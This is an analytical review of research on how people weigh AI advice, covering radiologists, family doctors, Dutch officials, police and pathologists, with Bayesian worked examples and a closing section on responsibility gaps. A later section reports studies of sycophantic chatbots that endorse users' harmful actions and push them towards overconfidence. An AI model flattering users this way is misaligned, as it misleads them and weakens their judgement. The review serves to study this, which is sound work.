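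The researchers were probably thinking of algorithm aversion, the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The two results are compatible because Logg's participants received a single estimate and had not seen the algorithm fail. In Dietvorst's control groups, people chose the algorithm more often than a human forecaster. Appreciation also weakened in Logg's experiments when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

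Algorithm appreciation also differs from automation bias, because people can appreciate advice and still give it too little weight. The figure of 163 pounds was really the average of 415 people's guesses. People should give such an average far more weight than one person's guess, so even a weight of 0.45 was too low. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate.

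### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared 227 professional radiologists with an ideal user. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions, in random order: the image alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various findings and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis concerns two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

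Most findings of this kind have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a finding as present if five experienced chest specialists, on average, put its probability above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. The results were similar, though, when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways.

The AI system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the system's shrank by about 18 per cent, but on average they did not become significantly more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did make them significantly more accurate, reducing their average error by 4 per cent. In a survey afterwards, only 16 per cent of the radiologists thought the system was inaccurate.

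To find out what went wrong, the researchers used a version of Bayes' rule that lets people give evidence the wrong weight:

odds after the advice = (own odds)^*d* × (strength of the advice)^*b*

An ideal user has *d* and *b* both equal to 1. The researchers estimated these weights from 68 of the radiologists, who had read the same patients with and without the AI. They estimated *d*, the weight on the radiologist's own reading, at 0.88 and *b*, the weight on the AI's, at 0.26. A doctor with those weights would raise the pneumonia patient's probability from 20 per cent to 34 per cent after the flag, while an ideal user would raise it to 67 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They reserve "automation bias" for people who give the AI more weight than their own information, a narrower meaning than most psychology research uses.

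Giving the AI's predictions too little weight cannot explain why they made some readings worse, because someone who adjusts an assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, does no worse than someone who leaves it unchanged. The harm came from another error, called signal dependence neglect, in which the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen for themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

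In the pneumonia example, the doctor had only the symptoms to go on, so the flag was new evidence. Suppose instead that she looks at the X-ray before seeing the AI's output and notices a shadow, and that the system flags an image exactly when it has that shadow. The shadow alone should take her from 20 to 67 per cent, and she should stay at 67 after seeing the flag, because it adds no information. If she treats the flag as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying her odds by 8 again to reach 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

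Double counting can even move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a finding, and the AI gives one patient a 30 per cent chance of having it. A radiologist who has noticed a marked shadow might have expected the AI to give 80 per cent, so the prediction should lower her estimate. If she considers the prediction in isolation, she will raise her estimate instead, because 30 per cent is higher than the 10 per cent average. When the AI's prediction lay between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them.

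The overall lack of benefit therefore came from gains and losses that nearly cancelled out. In about 25 per cent of readings, double counting would move a person in the right direction without overshooting. The AI's predictions reduced the average error in these readings by 0.095, on a scale where 1 means being certain of the wrong answer. They increased it by 0.042 in the 22 per cent of readings where double counting would move a person in the wrong direction, and by 0.032 in the other 52 per cent, where a person might overshoot. Weighted by how common they are, these changes come to an increase of about 0.002.

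The researchers estimated this study's ideal user by training a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and the probabilities that radiologists gave without AI. This benchmark would be off if radiologists knew something that those probabilities did not convey, and the researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance. Even without the model, the results show that radiologists fell short of an ideal user when the AI's predictions were uncertain, because those predictions made them less accurate, and extra information cannot, on average, make an ideal user less accurate.

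### Dipsticks and fact-checkers

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, report the same double counting among Danish family doctors. They gave 372 doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection and asked for a diagnosis and a treatment before and after showing them a further result. They randomly presented this result as either an AI prediction or a urine dipstick test, which doctors use routinely. The two were equally accurate.

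Physicians changed their beliefs 41 per cent less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. About a third largely ignored the AI. These physicians worked in clinics that used less technology, but their treatment and prescribing habits resembled those of the others. Those who used the AI wrongly treated positive and negative results as equally informative. This is like giving equal weight to the flag that multiplies the odds by 8 and the absence of a flag, which divides them by 4.5. When Huang and colleagues showed them the AI's result together with a redundant one, they counted the shared information twice. Together these errors led the physicians to prescribe more antibiotics.

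The 41 per cent is relative to the dipstick, not to an ideal user, so physicians who trusted dipsticks too much could have been closer to the ideal with the AI. They had also used dipsticks for years, while the AI was new to them. Doubting a new tool's stated accuracy is not irrational, but the double counting is harder to justify.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied members of the public and how much effort they put in. They paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants had a link to a Google search and a probability that the statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements given a 70 per cent probability were true. They explained this to the participants, so the experiment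 did not require deception.

Participants classified 73.5 per cent of the statements correctly, about the same as the AI alone would have (73.3 per cent). When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, which was no help, participants still got 62 per cent right through their own knowledge and checking. But when it gave a probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have done much better by copying the AI.

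Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when it was at 50 per cent. An ideal user who values their time would also check less when there is less to find. But an ideal user would not skip the search and then overrule the AI, and the participants' results on these statements suggest that they did this fairly often. The reduced effort itself did little harm. The researchers estimate that it made people's own evidence only 0.1 percentage points less likely to give the right answer overall, and 2.7 points less likely when the AI put the chance of truth below 25 per cent.

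The participants' main fault was overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Removing this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky contrast this with the radiologists, who gave their own readings roughly the right weight and the AI too little, and suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI system and the pay.

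The same habits reduce accuracy more when the AI is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to web search, classifies 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly. The researchers calculate that people who saw its probabilities would classify only 83.0 per cent correctly if they responded to a given probability as the participants did in 2024.

### Whether a reasonable mistake is a bias

These studies suggest that people give AI too little weight, while the experiments with planted errors seem to show that people give it too much. Part of the conflict is about what counts as a bias.

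Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that accepting a wrong answer from a usually accurate adviser is not a bias. He examines two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the first experiment, they reversed some of the AI's predictions so that only 58 per cent were right. In the second, people working alone did better than people with AI on the cases the AI got wrong, and the researchers took this as evidence of a harmful bias. Collins replies that participants could have avoided this only by ignoring the AI altogether, which would have been foolish given what they had been told. In the same data, anything that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions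 also made them less likely to follow right ones.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and use a different standard. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, regardless of the adviser's record. On this view, people who accept everything from a highly accurate system are merely complying, even if they score well. The best argument for this standard is that a hospital pays someone to check an AI system's output because some of it will be wrong. A reviewer who accepts all of it catches none of the errors, even if each acceptance was reasonable. Researchers can also count accepted errors without guessing what anybody believed.

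Suppose a reader answers 400 yes-or-no cases and gets 75 per cent right, while an AI system gets 90 per cent right and its errors are unrelated to the reader's. They will disagree on 120 cases, with the AI right in 90 and the reader right in 30. A reader who knows these rates and has no other information should follow the AI every time, which raises the number of correct answers from 300 to 360. This ideal reader follows the AI in the 30 disagreements where it is wrong, which is over-reliance by Raees and Papangelis's definition but not bias by Collins's argument.

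Collins has the stronger argument about this reader, because nobody can be at fault for failing to tell right advice from wrong when no available evidence distinguishes them. But his argument does not cover people who have that evidence. In Skitka's flight simulator, the instruments were always right, so an ideal user would have ignored the computer whenever it contradicted them. The same goes for an analyst who has a photograph of a baker's van in the file. An ideal user also decides whether to look for more evidence, and will look if a check takes a minute and an error could kill someone. People who defer to advice while ignoring decisive evidence, or evidence they could easily get, are biased by either standard.

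### Too little weight and too much deference

Suppose the reader of the 400 cases follows the AI in only half of their disagreements and can't tell when the AI is right. The reader accepts 45 good corrections and rejects 45, and accepts 15 wrong answers and rejects 15. The score is 330. A researcher who looks only at the 30 cases where the reader was right and the AI wrong will report that wrong advice overturned half of the reader's correct answers in those cases. A researcher who compares the reader with the ideal will report that the reader should have followed the AI twice as often when they disagreed. Both reports are accurate, but telling this reader to trust the AI less would prevent some of the 15 mistakes and lose three good corrections for each one prevented.

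Because the radiologists double count, they can give advice too little weight on average and still give it too much in a particular case. The doctor who has already seen the shadow and is at 67 per cent should stay there, giving the AI's flag no weight because it only repeats what she knows. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would give the flag about a quarter of its apparent strength and end at 76 per cent.

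Averages also combine people who respond differently. If the third of Danish physicians who largely ignored the AI did not move at all, the others would have had to move only about 12 per cent less than the dipstick group to produce the overall figure of 41 per cent. This rough calculation suggests that many of the physicians responded to the AI almost as they would to a familiar test. A campaign to increase trust in AI, aimed at the third who ignored it, would also reach the others.

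Collins believes that people usually give AI too little weight, and cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But a team can fall short in this way either by departing too often from an AI that is better than the person or by following too often an AI that is worse, so the result doesn't show whether people give AI too little weight or too much.

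The ideal decision also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The radiologists' own recommendations implied that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed finding, so a radiologist should order follow-up once the probability of a finding passes one third. A doctor who underweights the flag and reaches 34 per cent therefore makes the same decision as the ideal doctor at 67 per cent, and her error does no harm. In other work, a false alarm is the worse mistake. When the reader and the AI in the invented example disagree, the odds are 3 to 1 that the AI is right. If wrongly following the AI would be more than three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, as when it recommends bombing a building, an ideal user would reject its advice even though it is right nine times in ten overall.

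## Experiments on people who already favour an answer

People often favour one answer before they consult an AI system. A commander who believes that a district is hostile expects to hear that the warehouse holds rockets, and can get that confirmation in several ways. The simplest is selective adherence, which here means following the system only when it answers "rockets". The commander could also check the photographs only when the system answers "flour", and so never catch a mistaken "rockets". Asking a leading question can also produce the expected answer. Or the commander could keep asking until the system answers "rockets", and report only that answer to everyone else.

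Researchers have tested for selective adherence among citizens, civil servants, police officers, psychologists and pathologists. Other experiments show how a chatbot's agreement affects people, which is relevant to leading questions. None of these studies recorded which advice people chose to check, or how often they would have asked again. The best available guide to selective checking and repeated asking is a calculation of how much damage they could do.

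### When keeping one's view is correct

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. But someone who keeps a belief after hearing contrary advice may be reasoning well.

Suppose an officer is 80 per cent sure that a warehouse holds rockets. She consults an adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the warehouse contains, and whose errors are unrelated to hers. Her odds are 4 to 1. The adviser is three times as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong, so by Bayes' rule agreement multiplies her odds by 3 and disagreement divides them by 3:

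after agreement: 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or 92 per cent

after disagreement: 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 to 1, or 57 per cent

The officer should therefore still think rockets more likely than not after the adviser says "flour". Someone who saw only her verdicts would see her side with the adviser whenever it agreed with her and overrule it whenever it didn't. An ideal user would give the same verdicts, even though they look exactly like selective adherence.

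Her confidence is more revealing. An ideal user's confidence falls from 80 to 57 per cent after disagreement, while a biased user's stays near 80. The ideal user rises by only 12 points after agreement but falls by 23 after disagreement, so a person who moves 12 points in either direction gives disagreement too little weight, even though she looks even-handed. Her actions may also be revealing. If a strike requires 90 per cent certainty, she should recommend it only if the adviser agrees, and an officer who recommends it in both cases has ignored the adviser.

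She is also right to think better of advice that matches her view. In this example, advice is correct 92 per cent of the time when it agrees with her and 43 per cent of the time when it disagrees. If a researcher asks how far she trusts each recommendation, she should give a higher rating to the one that agrees with her. Several of the experiments on professionals measured this kind of trust.

### Three teachers and two contracts

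The most direct tests of selective adherence come from the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people to act as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards, so ordinary citizens could face this choice.

For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. They read that the score had proved 95 per cent accurate. Some read that an algorithm had produced it, and others that consultants had. The evaluations and scores always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation. Dismissing the teacher with the 4 counted as following the score.

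In the first study, which 605 citizens completed in February 2020, 11.5 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 11.9 per cent followed the consultants'. Roughly four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias, meaning that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. This agrees with the other experiments in which the machine label made little difference, but it doesn't show that participants gave the score the right weight. Anyone who believed the 95 per cent figure had good reason to follow the score more often than one time in nine, so these participants may have neglected it.

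The second study, in March 2020, repeated the first with a new sample of 904 citizens and again found no significant difference between the algorithm and the consultants (10.8 against 9.5 per cent). It also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent of those who saw the Moroccan surname dismissed the low-scoring teacher, compared with 8.6 per cent of those who saw a Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which suits a prediction made in advance, but not in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

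In the third study, in February 2021, 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies did the same task. The effect of the surname reversed. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent dismissed the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.3 per cent the one with a Dutch surname, a significant difference in a two-sided test (p = 0.020). Civil servants also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (4.8 against 8.6 per cent). The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent dismissed the low-scoring teacher.

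| Participants and teacher's surname | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, Dutch surname | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| Citizens, Moroccan surname | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, Dutch surname | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Civil servants, Moroccan surname | 2.7% | 7.1% |

Most of the selective adherence in the second study came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the surname changed the dismissal rate by one percentage point, or roughly 22 dismissals among 189 participants against 23 among 216. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reason that selective adherence probably occurs with both advisers, because the overall effect was significant and the difference between the advisers was not. That is a fair reading of the statistics, but there is very little direct evidence that citizens followed the algorithm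 selectively. The researchers had also predicted that an algorithm would make the bias worse by making prejudice seem objective, but the measured effect was smaller with the algorithm.

It is also unclear whether prejudice affected how participants used the advice. Only the teacher with the lowest score was ever given the surname El Amrani, so the results would have been the same if participants were more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by sometimes giving the surname to a teacher with a high score.

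Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the third study's reversal to the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to select families for investigation. The government had resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of algorithms in government, and many added criticism. The researchers believe the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination, at least for a while.

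The researchers considered two other explanations. Professional training might have taught officials to set prejudice aside, but the researchers doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Officials may also have wanted to look fair, especially since the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. The researchers find a sincere reaction to the scandal more plausible, but the design cannot confirm this because every civil servant answered after the scandal. Their best supporting evidence is that the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm almost as often as they followed the consultants (6.9 against 8.8 per cent). This suggests that the scandal made people distrust algorithms, but it does not show why officials treated the teacher with the Moroccan surname more leniently.

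The second and third studies combined show almost no effect of the surname. Participants dismissed the low-scoring teacher 7.8 per cent of the time when her surname was Moroccan and 8.4 per cent when it was Dutch. That average could hide two real effects in opposite directions, as the researchers' explanation implies. Still, the combined result is a reason not to cite the second study alone as proof that officials use algorithms to confirm stereotypes.

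Some American experiments do suggest selective adherence to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments published by Green and Chen in 2019, in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm's risk assessment more closely when it rated a black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk. These experiments compared the algorithm with no advice rather than with a human adviser, so they cannot show whether people would have treated a probation officer's assessment the same way.

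### Police officers, psychologists and pathologists

Professional experience can also make someone favour an answer, and it is a better guide than a stereotype. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied how experience affects Dutch police officers' response to AI advice. They gave 124 officers up to three written scenarios each: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, a mock-up of an AI system that the Dutch police were developing recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects.

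The researchers had interviewed officers to learn which place they would expect to be right. Officers said, for instance, that people who rob cash machines nearly always escape by motorway in a fast car, which favoured the place by the motorway entrance. The system then recommended the expected place or the other one at random, sometimes with a one-sentence reason. The officers chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

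Trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation matched the officer's professional opinion and 4.9 when it didn't. Giving a reason for the recommendation had no significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that even a well-explained recommendation is unlikely to overturn an officer's intuition.

The results don't require that conclusion. One of the trust questions asked whether the system had given a correct recommendation, and an officer with good grounds for expecting robbers to take the motorway should doubt a system that sends her elsewhere. The scenarios had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the officers doubted the system too much. The article also claims that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but even the unexpected ones scored well above the middle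 of the trust scale. Among officers who were given no reason for the recommendations, those who received expected ones reported more trust in technology generally than those who received unexpected ones. The researchers regard that difference as too small to matter, and suggest that the recommendations themselves may have caused it.

The article does not report how often officers followed expected and unexpected recommendations, only that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Its regression of choices on trust implies that the chance of following a recommendation was about 59 per cent at the average level of trust in expected recommendations and 57 per cent at the average for unexpected ones. The real gap could be much larger, because an officer can choose the motorway entrance for reasons unrelated to trust in the system. The choices of participants who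 received no recommendation would have shown how strongly officers leaned towards the motorway to begin with, but the researchers left this group out because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students assessed written cases and then saw a mock AI system's triage recommendations, which covered how urgently a patient needed care and of what kind. The study compared this advice with each participant's own first opinion, which is a better measure than what other members of the profession would expect. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their diagnoses.

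Such scepticism is appropriate if the expertise is real. A psychologist who is 95 per cent sure of a diagnosis should still be 86 per cent sure after an adviser who is right three times in four disagrees, while a student who was 60 per cent sure should fall to 33 per cent and change her mind. But the participants rated their own expertise, and an overconfident beginner would resist the advice just as an expert would. The finding shows that people who think they know more resist contrary advice more, but not whether their resistance is justified.

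*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an expert and an AI system err in the same direction. It appears to analyse the same experiment as *Stuck on Suggestions*, in which pathologists estimated tumour-cell percentages first without AI and then with it. Their estimates could be compared with correct answers.

Rosbach and colleagues first looked at cases in which the expert's first and final estimates and the AI's estimate all erred in the same direction, and the expert's final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. In these cases, each extra point between the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate went with about 0.61 extra points between the AI's estimate and the expert's final one. They acknowledge that this pattern is not enough to show confirmation bias. An expert who gave every AI estimate a weight of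 0.39, however close it was to their own, would produce the same figure.

So they estimated the weights separately. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and both were wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's had 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts apparently relied more on the AI when its error was similar to theirs.

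However, the choice of cases could have exaggerated this difference. Suppose the true figure is 40 per cent, an expert first says 70 and the AI says 42. The analysis leaves her out if she follows the AI and answers 44, because that is close enough to the truth, but it includes her if she answers 65. The cases with distant advice therefore include too many experts who resisted a good estimate, which makes the weight experts gave the AI's advice look smaller than it was. The cases with nearby advice are less affected, because someone who combines two wrong estimates on the same side of the truth usually remains wrong.

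Rosbach and colleagues found that a ten-second countdown weakened the connection between the expert's first estimate and the use of advice, although the researchers had predicted that time pressure would strengthen confirmation bias. The countdown also made experts rely on the AI more overall. Perhaps people in a hurry have less time to compare the advice with their own opinion.

Rosenbacke (2025) uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where wrong AI advice supports a clinician's wrong judgement. In Rosenbacke's experiment on the risk of recurring ear infections, which Rosbach and colleagues describe, almost none of the physicians revised a wrong judgement after the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. Because the physician in such a case was already wrong before seeing the advice, the AI's agreement does harm only if it stops her from doing something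 that would have revealed the mistake, such as ordering another test or asking a colleague.

### Checking selectively and asking again

Suppose the officer who is 80 per cent sure judges 1,000 warehouses and the adviser gives an opinion on each. They agree on 650, and both are wrong about 50 of those. They disagree on 350, and she is wrong about 150 of those. If a check always reveals the truth, checking every disagreement finds three of her mistakes for every seven checks, while checking the agreements finds one for every 13. Checking only the disagreements would miss the 50 mistakes she shares with the adviser.

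An officer with time for only 350 checks should therefore spend all of them on disagreements. Checking only unwelcome advice can be the best use of limited time, even though it looks like confirmation bias. The drawback is that the remaining mistakes are all of the same kind. If the officer always leans towards rockets, all 50 are harmless buildings that she reports as rocket stores. An army that counts only the mistakes her checks uncover will never learn about these 50.

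This habit is reasonable only when time is scarce. An officer with a free afternoon has no excuse for leaving advice unchecked because it matches their own view, especially when a mistake could kill someone.

Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Mendel and colleagues in which 13 per cent of psychiatrists, after making a preliminary diagnosis, looked for information that would confirm it and neglected information that might not. Those psychiatrists were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. The study did not involve AI. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recorded how much time people spent after seeing an AI's prediction, but it compared cases by how certain the AI was, not by whether the AI agreed with the person. A researcher could test for selective checking by recording people's first answers, randomly showing them advice that supports or contradicts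 those answers, and tracking which files they open next.

Asking repeatedly weakens the evidence in a different way. Suppose the officer asks up to three times, gets an independent answer each time, stops as soon as one agrees with her, and reports only that one. If she is right, the chance of at least one agreement in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or 98 per cent. If she is wrong, it is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. The strength of the reported agreement is therefore:

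0.984 / 0.578 = 1.70

This raises the odds from 4:1 to 6.8:1, or 87 per cent. A commander who assumes she asked only once will think the agreement justifies 92 per cent. With no limit on the number of attempts, she would eventually get agreement even if she were wrong, so the report would justify no more than the original 80 per cent.

The officer herself knows how many times she asked. If the adviser disagreed twice before agreeing, her confidence should fall two steps and rise one, ending at 57 per cent. To feel confirmed, she would have to forget or explain away the first two answers, whereas the commander can be misled without making any mistake in reasoning.

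Answers from a language model are seldom as independent as this calculation assumes. A model that always gives the same answer is no more likely to confirm a false belief on the third attempt than on the first, so its agreement would still justify 92 per cent confidence. But people who ask again often reword the question, and may reveal the answer they hope for. Participants in the experiments on teachers, police officers and pathologists couldn't ask again, because each case came with one fixed recommendation.

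### Chatbots that agree with the user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a simple example of a leading question. If someone asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?", it will probably say that they are. It will probably also agree if the person asks whether films are getting shorter. The paper attributes this partly to training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which rewards answers that people like.

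Agreement from an adviser of this kind is weaker evidence. Suppose the officer states her view first, and the adviser repeats it half the time and otherwise judges honestly with its usual accuracy of 75 per cent. It now agrees with her 87.5 per cent of the time when she is right and 62.5 per cent of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement therefore has a strength of 1.4 (87.5 divided by 62.5), which justifies raising her confidence from 80 to 85 per cent. Disagreement is half as common as before, but it still justifies lowering her confidence from 80 to 57 per cent, because the adviser disagrees only when it is judging honestly.

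Earlier work measured sycophancy as agreement with a user's explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that this misses "social sycophancy", in which a model approves of the user's actions or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the model may reassure them that they didn't, which contradicts their claim but still tells them what they want to hear.

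Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done, as a share of the answers that took a clear position. Another language model classified the answers. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the human rate was 39 per cent and the models' rate was on average "47% higher". Judging by how the results are labelled, this seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 86 per cent. A relative increase would put them at about 57 per cent. On 6,560 statements describing problematic actions, such as deceiving or harming someone, the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

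The third test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models on average cleared the writer in 51 per cent of them. The models were far more lenient than the forum, but it is harder to tell whether they were siding with the user in particular, because a model might be equally lenient towards everyone. A stricter test would give the same model the same dispute from the other person's point of view and see whether it changed sides.

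Two experiments with 1,604 people then measured the effect on users. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that forum readers had judged to be their fault, and read either an endorsing or a critical AI answer. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about one and a half points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version made them feel about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

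Participants rated the sycophantic answers as 9 per cent better in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to return to it. The sycophantic answers also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain why they made people less willing to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

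These differences are between a sycophantic model and a critical one, so they don't show how a sycophantic model compares with no model. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers had instructed the alternative model to be critical. Some of the difference may come from that criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the second experiment, nobody heard the other side of the participants' real conflicts, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct.

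Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, recorded people's opinions beforehand, which helps with the first problem. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people discussed one of four political topics with a chatbot that either supported their opinion or challenged it. Short conversations with the supportive chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their opinions, while the chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People also preferred the supportive chatbot and chose it when they could, which has much the same result as asking repeatedly until an adviser agrees.

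Participants considered the supportive chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. They were right about the challenging one but failed to see that the supportive one was biased too. A chatbot that will support any opinion, or challenge any opinion, gives no evidence about whether a particular one is correct. People who can't recognise sycophancy have no reason to discount it, and will be 92 per cent confident when the chatbot's agreement justifies only 85 per cent.

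Rathje and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. One-sided facts accounted for the greater extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed talking to the chatbot. If that is right, removing the compliments from a chatbot's answers would not stop people from becoming more extreme and certain. A list of the signs that a warehouse holds rockets, with no mention of the baker's vans, could still make an analyst too certain even if it contained no compliments.

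These findings about users all come from personal conflicts or political opinions, and no participant was deciding what to do about a patient or a military target. The studies of police officers, psychologists and pathologists concern high-stakes work, but their participants judged written scenarios or stored images with no real consequences. The systems' recommendations also did not depend on what the user had said. The claim that a sycophantic model would make a doctor or an intelligence officer more certain of a mistake is therefore a plausible extrapolation. Professionals may have colleagues who will contradict them and evidence that a person describing a quarrel with a friend lacks. But they also have less time, and a well-argued answer that supports their first impression gives them a reason to stop investigating.

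Careful reasoning may not be enough to protect people from a sycophantic AI. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even an ideal Bayesian can spiral into a false belief while talking to one. The user proposes an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI also affirms.

The officer's example shows one way this could happen. If she asks the echoing adviser three times, hears agreement each time and doesn't allow for the echoing, her confidence rises from 80 per cent to 92, then 97, then 99. If she knew how often the adviser echoed her, and each answer was independent of the last, the three agreements would justify only 85, then 89, then 92 per cent. She would therefore think she had a one in a hundred chance of being wrong when the true figure was about one in twelve.

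## Philosophical arguments and formal measures of who is responsible

Suppose the officer with the echoing adviser is wrong, and an army destroys a flour warehouse on her recommendation. Whether she deserves blame depends on what philosophers call the control condition and the knowledge condition. She meets the first if she was free to recommend against the strike. She meets the second if she knew the facts that mattered, or would have known them had she taken reasonable care.

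The same conditions explain how people usually assign responsibility for machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gives the example of a candle. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible, because everyone knows what a candle can do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no reason to expect it. In other cases nobody is responsible. If a technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society bears the cost.

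### Machines that learn

Matthias argues that when machines keep learning after they are sold, there are many more harms for which nobody is responsible. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a financial loss. The manufacturer did not program the lifts to do this and could not have predicted it, because they had changed their own settings since installation. It also could not have removed such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he wants moral practice and the law to change.

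Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets, but reaches the opposite practical conclusion. He argues that no one could fairly be held responsible if such a weapon committed an atrocity, because the designers built it to make its own choices, the commanding officer could not control those choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he considers using these weapons unethical.

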